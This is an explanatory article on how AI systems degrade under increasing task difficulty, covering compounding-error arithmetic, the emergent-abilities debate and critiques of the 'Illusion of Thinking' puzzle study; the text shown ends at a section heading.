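# Sudden collapse and gradual degradation in AI systems under stress

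## What does it mean for an AI system to fail suddenly or gradually?

Any AI system does worse when conditions become hard enough, as problems get larger, tasks get longer, inputs accumulate or someone tries to break it. The decline is gradual if the success rate falls a little with each increase in difficulty, and sudden if the system performs well up to some point and almost always fails beyond it. Tests of AI have produced both patterns.

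Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested the language model DeepSeek V3 on programming, web research and document tasks, grouped by how long a person would need to complete them. It succeeded in 92.9% of attempts both on tasks of up to five minutes and on tasks of five to thirty minutes, 84.8% on tasks of thirty minutes to two hours, and 79.8% on longer tasks.

In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, move objects between rooms and containers in a simulated puzzle. They varied how many things it had to track. In a hundred attempts at each setting, it always succeeded with five things and never with twenty or more.

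Engineers have names for both patterns. Google Cloud's guide for online services, *Design for graceful degradation*, describes graceful degradation as a design approach in which a system keeps working under high load, possibly with reduced performance or accuracy. For example, Google Search gives priority to higher-ranked web pages under heavy traffic, which may make the results less accurate, and recomputes them once the load falls. A weak analogue television signal gives a picture with static and distortion, whereas a digital picture generally stays clear until the signal drops below a minimum strength, and then it can vanish. The FCC, the US communications regulator, calls this the "cliff effect" in its *Troubleshooting Guide for Digital-to-Analog Converter Boxes and Digital Televisions*.

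### Terms

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model's context is all the text it can read when it produces the next token, including its own earlier output, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, often at great length, before it answers.

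An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action with a tool, such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and chooses the next action. DeepSeek V3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 worked as agents in the tests above. A run is one complete attempt by a model or agent at one task.

The stress variable is the quantity that testers increase. Khanal and colleagues used the time a person would need to do the task, and Song and Cai used the number of things to track. The success curve plots the share of runs that succeed against the stress variable.

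The choice of stress variable affects how abrupt a failure looks on a chart. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) includes among its test problems the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. A stack of *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023. If a model solves the puzzle with eight disks but fails with ten, its performance drops sharply when plotted against the number of disks. When plotted against the number of moves, the same drop is spread over a fourfold increase in the length of the solution.

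### Four meanings of "sudden"

The word most often means only that the success curve is steep. One measure of steepness is the 90-to-10 ratio, the factor by which the stress variable must rise for success to fall from 90% to 10%. In Song and Cai's puzzle the ratio is below 4, because success was perfect with five things to track and had disappeared by twenty. DeepSeek V3's ratio is unknown because its success never came near 10% in the tasks above. Steep curves are common in tests with artificial problems. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of algebra problems, seven models scored 100% on problems with 2 to 12 parallel branches, and all seven models' scores dropped sharply between 15 and 25 branches. The best-known case is probably *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which the accuracy of reasoning models on puzzles declined gradually and then collapsed to near zero.

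A stricter definition compares the curve with exponential decay. Suppose an agent must get every step of a task right, and each step has an independent 2% chance of going wrong. The chances multiply, so success after *n* steps is 0.98ⁿ, or about 90% at five steps, 49% at 35 and 10% at 114. Changing the error rate changes these step counts, but success always takes about 22 times as many steps to fall to 10% as to fall to 90%. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) proposes this multiplication as a general law for an ideal reasoning model. If accuracy on two independent problems joined together equals the product of the separate accuracies, then the logarithm of accuracy falls in proportion to complexity. Exponential decay is the natural baseline because it requires no breaking point and no change in the model along the way. A faster fall requires further explanation, such as later steps being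 harder or one error making the next more likely.

Whether agents' success rates fall faster than exponential decay predicts is hard to settle. Khanal and colleagues argue that they do. Mistral Nemo, one of the weaker of their ten models, succeeded in 53.5% of runs on the shortest tasks. They estimate that the next group of tasks is twice as long, for which exponential decay predicts a success rate of 0.535², or about 29%, but the model managed only 12.1%. This result depends on their estimate of task length. If the longer tasks were really about 3.4 times as long, exponential decay would predict about 12%, and the two groups could easily differ that much in human working time, since one covers tasks of up to five minutes and the other covers tasks of five to thirty. By the same method, DeepSeek V3 did slightly better than predicted on tasks of half an hour to two hours, at 84.8% against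 74.5%, though the margins of error overlap. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, built tasks whose steps could be counted directly. Exponential decay fitted best in 28 of 36 pairings of a model with a type of task. Mittal describes the other eight as thresholds, with strong models near perfect up to some critical length.

At a jump in the mathematical sense, success changes by a fixed amount however small the increase in stress. If the curve is merely steep, a tester who raises the stress in small enough increments will find settings where the model succeeds 70% or 40% of the time. No test of a language model can directly demonstrate a jump, because testers have a limited number of runs and most stress variables come in whole numbers. Practical definitions are looser. The nuclear safety and security glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "cliff edge effect"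 by an abrupt transition in a facility's status after "a small deviation in a parameter", without specifying how small.

Song and Cai ask whether success falls by more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings. Their main settings were far apart, at 5, 10, 20 and 40 things to track, but a finer scan put the break for Claude Haiku 4.5 near 14. They call the pattern a phase transition, after changes of state such as boiling, but say they do not mean this in the strict physical sense. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the similarly cautious term "phase-transition-like" for the pattern in most of its tasks, a stable stretch followed by a rapid drop. A true jump would have no intermediate range of difficulty, but the study describes one in which models stated the rules correctly and then broke them, or stopped too early.

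Finally, a failure may persist after the stress has gone, regardless of how steep it was. A digital picture disappears abruptly but comes back as soon as the signal does. Some failures of computer systems sustain themselves. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a server that fails from overload, which shifts its traffic to the remaining servers and makes them more likely to fail too. Once enough servers are down, the rest cannot handle even ordinary traffic, and the outage can outlast the surge that began it. This gap between the stress at which a system collapses and the lower stress at which it recovers is called hysteresis. An ordinary success curve cannot reveal hysteresis in an agent, because every run starts afresh. A tester would have to raise the stress and lower it again within the same run.

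### Three levels of observation

A failure can also look sudden or gradual depending on whether one observes a single run, repeated runs of the same task, or an average over many tasks.

The outcome of a single run usually shows only whether the system succeeded, not how it went wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied failed runs of an agent that fixes software bugs. They restarted the agent many times from intermediate steps and counted how often it still succeeded from each one. In 17 of 47 failed runs, which they call cliffs, a single drop made up at least half of the total loss in the chance of success. In the other 30, which they call erosion, the loss was more spread out.

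In the same experiment, the agent attempted each of 150 tasks eight times and succeeded in 68% of runs overall, but few tasks had a success rate near that average. The agent solved 77 tasks every time and 28 never, and only 21 tasks had between two and six successes out of eight.

Averages over tasks can mislead even more. Suppose an agent faces five programming tasks, each in versions that require changes to more and more files. On task A, it always succeeds when it has to change 10 files or fewer and always fails when it has to change more. The limit is 20 files for task B, 30 for C, 40 for D and 50 for E.

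| Files to change | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 25 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 35 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 45 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 55 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each task collapses completely between one row and the next, yet the average declines in a straight line. The average cannot fall steeply, however, if every task declines gradually. If the average over a fixed set of tasks falls by 60 points between two settings, at least one task must have fallen by 60 points or more. A steep drop in the average is therefore good evidence that individual tasks also dropped steeply, but a gradual decline doesn't show whether they failed suddenly or gradually.

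DeepSeek V3's gentle slope at the start of this section does not follow any one task as it gets harder, because each of Khanal and colleagues' length groups contains different tasks. The averages also mix kinds of work that behave differently. Across all ten models, the average share of each task completed fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming between the shortest and longest tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Time horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed half the time, call for the same caution because they also come from averages over many tasks. This is less of a problem for Song and Cai's result, because each setting had a hundred generated puzzles of the same type, and rates of 100% and 0% rule out a hidden mixture of easy and hard ones.

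Failure can also look sudden in a single run but gradual across many runs. With a 2% chance of a fatal error at each step, every failed run breaks at one definite step, but the success rate over a thousand runs falls along a smooth exponential curve as the number of steps grows. Pass-or-fail scoring can make a gradual loss look abrupt. Khanal and colleagues point out that an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks gets the same failing mark as an agent that completes one.

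Song and Cai also compared the agent's own record of the puzzle with the puzzle's true state in failing runs. Near the breaking point, Claude Haiku 4.5's record was on average 84% accurate three steps before its first invalid action, 68% two steps before, 51% one step before, and 39% at the action itself. Because these figures are averages over many runs, they could reflect either a fairly quick decline within each run or a loss of most accuracy in a single step, which came earlier in some runs than in others.

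### Why the difference matters in practice

People who deploy AI systems usually test them under milder conditions than the systems will face in use. How well these tests predict performance under harsher conditions depends on whether performance falls gradually or suddenly. In one of Mittal's tasks, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each one to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, succeeded every time with chains of two and four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% of the time with sixteen. Extrapolating from the score at eight links with exponential decay would have predicted 76% at sixteen.

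Small sample size is part of the problem. Mittal's scores on this task are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests fifteen trials per setting, and a perfect score in fifteen trials is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 82%. If the true rate were 82% at four links, exponential decay alone would reduce it to 45% at sixteen. A short test with few trials is therefore a poor guide even when the decline is gradual. More trials would solve this problem if the decay is exponential, because a tester who knows the per-step error rate accurately can calculate the rest of the curve. But if there is a threshold, running more trials below it won't show where it is.

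One model's threshold is also a poor guide to another's. In Song and Cai's puzzle, performance broke down near 14 things to track for Claude Haiku 4.5, 16 for GPT-4o, 19 for the smaller GPT-4o mini and 10 for Llama-3 70B. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and anyone using a newer one would have to measure its threshold separately.

How suddenly an agent fails within a single run also determines whether anyone has time to step in. Near the breaking point, Claude Haiku 4.5's record of the puzzle usually went wrong before its first invalid action, by a median of two steps. In their software tasks, Shen and colleagues found a longer median gap of six steps, in runs that averaged about 61, between the largest loss in the chance of success and the point after which the agent had little prospect of recovering. Six steps might be enough for a supervisor to halt the agent and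 start again, if the supervisor could see the loss as it happened. But someone supervising an agent at ordinary work lacks the means these studies used to detect failures. Song and Cai had a simulator that recorded the true state of the puzzle at every step, and Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 restarts for each failed run they examined.

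## Can small, steady errors look like a collapse?

A model that makes mistakes at a constant rate will fail at long tasks even though nothing in it breaks. If errors are independent and any one of them makes the task fail, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes an *n*-step task with probability *p*ⁿ.

If *p* is the model's accuracy on each step, solving *p*ⁿ = *s* gives the task length at which it succeeds at rate *s*, which is *n* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this the horizon length. The model succeeds half the time on tasks of about 69 steps if *p* is 0.99, and about 693 steps if *p* is 0.999.

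| Accuracy per step | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 50% | Steps at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 7 | 22 |
| 99% | 10 | 69 | 229 |
| 99.9% | 105 | 693 | 2,301 |
| 99.99% | 1,054 | 6,931 | 23,025 |

The 90-to-10 ratio is about 22 at any error rate because dividing the last column of the table by the second cancels the formula's ln(*p*) and leaves ln(0.1)/ln(0.9). A better model's curve has the same shape but falls later.

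The ratio also holds when some assumptions are relaxed. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects half of them, only 0.5% of steps are fatal, so its 50% horizon doubles to about 138 steps and the ratio stays at 22. The ratio gets smaller if the error rate rises during the task, as Sinha and colleagues observed in their experiments. It gets larger if results are averaged over easy and hard tasks.

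Compounding errors were an early explanation for collapses in language models. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a number-selection problem, and found that accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero as the problems grew. They argued that early mistakes spoil later steps. But a constant error rate doesn't fit the multiplication results well. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit problems right. Long multiplication takes nine single-digit products for those problems and 25 for five-digit by five-digit ones. A constant error rate would therefore give about 23% accuracy (0.59^(25/9)) on the larger problems, but actual accuracy was near zero. Instead of doing long multiplication, the models may have matched fragments of calculations seen in training, as Dziri and colleagues also hypothesized. That method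 would fail on large, unfamiliar problems.

### How a chart can sharpen the curve

The figure of 22 applies only if the stress variable is proportional to the number of steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve the puzzle 94% of the time with six disks, 77% with eight, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. The 90-to-10 ratio, measured in disks, is only about 1.7. If the number of steps grows with the square of the stress variable, as it does with the number of digits in long multiplication, the ratio is the square root of 22, or about 4.7.

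A logarithmic horizontal axis has a similar effect. When 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps are spaced equally along it, the same model's scores of 99%, 90%, 37% and almost zero look like a plateau followed by a cliff. On a linear axis, the curve has no plateau and falls fastest at the start. The clearest chart has a linear horizontal axis and a logarithmic vertical one, where exponential decay is a straight line and a curve that bends downward is falling faster than exponentially.

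Widely spaced test points can also make a gradual decline look like a sudden drop. If one setting has *r* times as many steps as the one before it, a constant error rate per step reduces success from *s* to *s* to the power *r*. The largest possible drop is 25 percentage points if the number of steps doubles, 47 if it quadruples and 70 if it rises tenfold. Song and Cai's criterion for an abrupt break, a drop of more than 30 points between settings that mostly doubled, is therefore a reasonable test if the agent's work grows in proportion to the number of things it tracks. If the work grows with the square of that number, each doubling quadruples the steps, and steady errors could meet the criterion.

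All-or-nothing scoring can also make small, steady errors look like a collapse. Suppose an agent fills in spreadsheets and gets each entry right 99% of the time, however long the spreadsheet is. With partial credit, its average score stays at about 99%. But if a spreadsheet counts only when every entry is right, the agent's expected success rate is 37% with 100 entries and 0.004% with 1,000.

Pass marks can produce an even steeper curve. Suppose an exam has 100 independent questions and a pass mark of 80. A model that answers each question correctly 85% of the time passes about 93% of the time, but at 75% accuracy it passes only 15% of the time. With 1,000 questions and the same 80% pass mark, a drop of about three points in accuracy causes a similar fall in the pass rate. A gradual loss of accuracy therefore produces a real threshold in the outcome, which becomes sharper as the exam gets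 longer.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have debated these effects at length in a related setting, where the horizontal axis is model size instead of task difficulty. The curves rise instead of falling, but the arithmetic is the same. On a 100-step task, improving *p*, the chance of getting each step right, from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the overall success rate from 0.6% to 37%.

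*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a set of short arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and then accuracy jumped. Wei and colleagues recognised that exact-match scoring might hide gradual improvement. On six tasks they also measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model assigns more probability to the right answer. The loss fell even among small models whose scores were flat. But they doubted that scoring was the whole explanation, partly because measures that give partial credit also rose abruptly on three tasks.

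In the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, it gets a whole answer of *L* tokens right with probability of about *p* to the power *L*, so smooth gains in *p* produce a steep rise in accuracy on long answers. The expected number of wrong tokens, about *L*(1 − *p*), changes smoothly.

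"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four sizes of GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the same answers were scored in two ways, accuracy on the longer answers rose abruptly with model size, but the number of token edits needed to correct an answer fell smoothly. On larger test sets, even the smallest model scored above chance. Small tests easily miss such low accuracy. A model that gets each of five digits right 30% of the time would get about 0.24% of complete answers right, and would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions.

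Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence, and two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases that Wei identified by hand. They then created "emergent" abilities in image models by changing the scoring. Small networks improved smoothly at classifying handwritten characters one at a time, but appeared to gain the ability suddenly when they had to classify several correctly to get any credit.

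The image experiments prove that scoring can create a jump, and the arithmetic results are good evidence that it did so for GPT-3. The other evidence is weaker. The 92% figure means little without knowing how many tasks used those two metrics, and four models, the largest 26 times the size of the next, cannot show that improvement was smooth between those sizes. However, the simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues weaken part of the 2022 evidence, because two of the partial-credit measures, BLEU and ROUGE, can change steeply when the error rate changes slightly. The researchers limited their conclusion to some of the claimed abilities and did not rule out real jumps.

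Later work has found abrupt changes that better scoring does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models' test scores throughout training with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On four of twelve tests, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues also scored two of the four with continuous measures and found the same threshold. One of these measures was the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only towards that of a model that gives every option equal probability, so this improvement was not a gain in ability. Performance rose gradually after the threshold, so only the start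 of the improvement was abrupt.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that sudden jumps and gradual improvement could both be real. They trained small models to do addition, using 200 random starting points for each size, and tested them on longer sums than those in training. At many sizes, the models split into one group that had learned to handle the longer sums and another that largely had not, and the split remained when performance was scored on a continuous measure. As size increased, the share of successful models rose fairly smoothly. Someone who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump where the average over many models would rise gradually.

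*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers don't yet know which of the remaining jumps reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

### When only a complete answer is useful

A collapse can be harmful even when it comes from all-or-nothing scoring. Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and of little help. The same goes for partial credit on a computer program that must run or a proof that must hold. Users care about the all-or-nothing score on these tasks, and a model with 99% accuracy per step is almost useless to them at 1,000 steps. For a long translation, where a few mistakes do limited damage, partial credit is closer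 to what the user cares about.

Developers still need the graded score to find the cause. If accuracy per step is constant, no particular task length triggers failure, and halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can manage. If accuracy per step drops at a certain length, developers have to find out what changes at that length.

Graded scores are less reliable for predicting all-or-nothing ones. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests. On one science test, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with training computation for about 90% of questions. When they compared the right answer with the wrong options, this was true of only about 40%, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened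 the relationship further. Using the Brier score instead did not restore it. A model's choice also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options, which are harder to predict than the probability of the right answer.

### Checking a claimed cliff

A reader can often test a claimed collapse using the published scores, after establishing how many steps each setting requires. In Mittal's hidden-chain task, the number of links is a fair count of steps. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate fell by 74 points between eight links and sixteen, about three times the largest drop that a constant error rate can produce when the number of steps doubles.

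How strongly such a drop suggests a real change depends on the number of trials. With fifteen trials per setting, a model with a constant error rate would show a drop this large less than once in 200 comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A sudden change can also appear by chance if researchers look at many curves before choosing one to report. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo note that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations, and a few would probably show a jump by luck. Mittal had only 36 pairings of a model with a task type, so a 74-point drop was unlikely to appear by chance.

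If the drop remains after these checks, step-by-step scores for the same runs can help explain it. Success rates alone don't show whether the later steps are harder or the model becomes less accurate as it goes along. Testing the model on only the later steps, with a correct record of all earlier ones, would separate these two causes.

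## Does accuracy collapse when puzzles get harder?

The best-known evidence that accuracy collapses when puzzles get harder comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple released in June 2025 and later published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Dziri and colleagues had already found a similar collapse in older models, and Shojaee and colleagues tested whether reasoning models would do better.

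### Four puzzles of adjustable size

They chose four puzzles that a tester can enlarge without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Size | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks (*n*) | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers along a line with one empty space | Checkers of each colour (*n*) | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
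| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Actor–agent pairs | 11 for three pairs and a two-person boat |
| Blocks World | Restack lettered blocks in a given order | Blocks | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

These scales count real objects, but an extra object adds a very different amount of work in each puzzle. One more disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi, whereas one more block adds only a move or so. River Crossing has no single formula for solution length because the length also depends on how many people the boat holds (*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, 2026).

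Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its standard counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of effort and a smaller model trained on R1's output. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and a simulator checked every move. A solution didn't have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move made it wrong.

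On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Its accuracy declined much more gradually in Blocks World, where it was already down to 44.1% at four blocks but did not collapse until 30.

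Models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most were well short of their token limits. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues also checked the candidate solutions in Claude's reasoning on the Tower of Hanoi. With up to four disks, it often found a correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. With five to seven, its later candidates were somewhat better than its earlier ones. With eight or more, almost none were correct.

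### Objections to the test

Critics first asked whether the models had reached their token limit. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that the AI model Claude Opus largely wrote, Lawsen (2025) estimated that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens. At that rate, a list of moves for 12 disks would take about 41,000 tokens and fit within the limit of 64,000, but a list for 13 disks would not. Eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens, and in a corrected version Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before they reached the limit. Lawsen argues instead that models cut long answers short even when they have tokens left. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

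Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move comes too early for shortened answers to explain the failures. If a model had only cut its list of moves short, the moves it did list would be correct. But the first error typically came around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks, and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight. Shojaee and colleagues also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper.

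Other tests support the view that the length of a single answer explains little of the collapse. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi, and the limit never cut off an answer. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each request starting from the position the last one had reached. The model still had trouble at around eight disks.

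The objection about River Crossing was more damaging. A boat that holds three people cannot get more than five pairs across under the puzzle's rules, but the original experiments included larger groups, and models were marked as failing when they did not solve them. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues say their conclusion stands because most models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

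The corrected puzzle shows that the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a range of solvable versions, ten times each. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, but it reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. The larger boat allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back, which gets 100 pairs across in 197 trips. A plot of success against the number of pairs could therefore fall and then rise again.

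Lawsen also objected to the instructions for Blocks World, which asked for the shortest solution even though the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is computationally hard in general, but finding a reasonably short one is easy. A model that followed the instructions may have faced a harder problem than the one it was graded on.

Finally, the models were not allowed to write programs. Lawsen asked several of them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to test reasoning, and compared writing code to using software in a calculus exam. They added that programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data.

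That reply is fair but limited. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a correct program shows that a model can reproduce the method, but not that it can apply the method move by move. But for someone who only needs the puzzle solved, the experiment measures a handicap that a model that can run code would not have.

### Slips or a limit on reasoning?

A model could have the right plan for the Tower of Hanoi and still fail because it makes an occasional mistake in a long list of moves. DeepSeek-R1's results fit this explanation. If its 18.2% success rate at eight disks came from a constant error rate, that error rate would be about 0.7% per move. The model would succeed 81% of the time with five disks, 43% with seven and 3% with nine. With a 3% success rate, 25 attempts would often produce no successes.

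At the same error rate, half of all ten-disk attempts would have their first mistake within the first 104 moves, close to what Shojaee and colleagues observed. Early mistakes are therefore good evidence against a shortage of tokens as the cause, but a constant error rate would produce them.

Shojaee and colleagues also gave models the algorithms for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Performance did not improve, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They concluded that the models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding a strategy. But if a model already had the right plan, giving it the algorithm would not prevent mistakes in carrying it out.

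*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a cleaner test, which kept the puzzle at ten disks and asked for only the first *c* moves. The disks were labelled at random so that a memorised solution would not work, and the instructions gave an explicit rule for which disk to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* increased. Neither the size of the puzzle nor the difficulty of finding a plan changed, so the likely cause is the number of moves to be executed.

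Shojaee and colleagues ran one experiment that gave evidence against a version of this explanation. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and a parameter called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, a model always takes the most likely token. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at this setting, at eight disks instead of nine, so random choice of tokens was not the main cause. But a model can make mistakes without randomness. At a temperature of zero, it also gives nearly the same answer every time, so each size of the Tower of Hanoi effectively produces a single pass or fail. A success curve made this way will look like a step whatever the reason for the failure.

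The case for a limit on reasoning is stronger in the other puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi but failed at the 11 moves of River Crossing with three pairs, going wrong as early as move four. An error rate of 0.7% per move would give 93% success over 11 moves. In one sample of its working on the puzzle with only two pairs, the model flagged a rule violation that had not occurred. Errors like these come from misjudging the rules or choosing bad moves, and they can occur even when the solution is short.

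Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more pairs may be rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training. Dziri and colleagues had earlier made a similar suggestion, that models match fragments of familiar calculations. If Shojaee and colleagues are right, models are limited by how much a puzzle differs from familiar examples, which its size measures only indirectly.

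Even in the Tower of Hanoi, some failures happened because the models had lost track of the plan or never had one, rather than because they slipped on a move. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns, the pair began to struggle at four disks, a puzzle that can be solved in 15 moves. In most trials, the models made no illegal moves but shifted disks back and forth without finishing.

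A constant error rate per move also does not explain why models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. If models regularly made mistakes earlier on larger puzzles, it would not explain that either, because the larger puzzle would have to raise the error rate from the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. A few such cases prove little, since an error rate of 0.7% per move would end 28% of attempts within 50 moves.

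Defenders of the reasoning-limit view can also accept that slips cause the failures. They can argue that a system that reasons reliably should catch many of its own mistakes, so uncorrected slips are themselves a failure of reasoning. Checking a move in the Tower of Hanoi requires only knowing which disks are on top of two pegs, and the models usually had plenty of tokens left for checking. Critics reply that a person writing out a thousand moves by hand would probably slip too, and nobody would conclude that the person didn't understand the puzzle.

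The two explanations predict different kinds of first error. In *LEAD* (2026), the model writes down each move and the resulting position, so a tester can see whether it chose the wrong move or chose correctly and recorded the result wrongly. On present evidence, slips explain the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi well, while poor choices better explain the collapse in River Crossing.

### Newer models on the same puzzles

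*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, tested six models on nine puzzles. Three of the puzzles came from the Apple study: the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. The others included Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and Boolean satisfiability, in which the solver assigns true or false to variables so that every clause of a formula holds. Programs checked each answer and accepted it only if it obeyed all the rules.

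The newer models got further, but none solved everything. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of all tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Both remained stable throughout River Crossing, where the other four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often failed from the second level. GPT-5 Pro also lasted longest in Checker Jumping. In the Tower of Hanoi, all six models passed the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth, which even GPT-5 Pro, the best model overall, failed. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than all six and may be able to solve much harder versions of these puzzles.

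Averaged over all the puzzles, success fell most between levels three and four. This is weak evidence of a sudden collapse because the researchers constructed the difficulty scale themselves. They sorted puzzles into five or six levels meant to represent comparable increases in difficulty across very different tasks. They describe level three as where systematic errors begin to appear, and level five as "beyond typical LRM [large reasoning model] capacity". Because they defined the upper levels partly by expected failure, models will tend to fail at those levels.

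The study defines the collapse threshold as the difficulty at which accuracy falls most steeply. Every declining curve that isn't a straight line has such a point, so finding one does not show that the decline was abrupt. Some of the failures at high levels may also have occurred because the model ran out of tokens. The researchers set the token limit high enough to avoid cutting answers off at the lower levels but did not raise it for harder puzzles, and they counted an answer as a "collapse" if the model did not produce a complete, readable solution within the limit. Critics had wrongly suspected the same problem in the Apple study.

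The researchers expected genuine reasoning to degrade gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly, but their own analysis undermines this test. They note that with a constant error rate per move, accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapses sharply as disks are added. A model that applied the right algorithm with rare slips would therefore show the abrupt drop they associate with pattern matching.

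### Logic problems and a constructed scale

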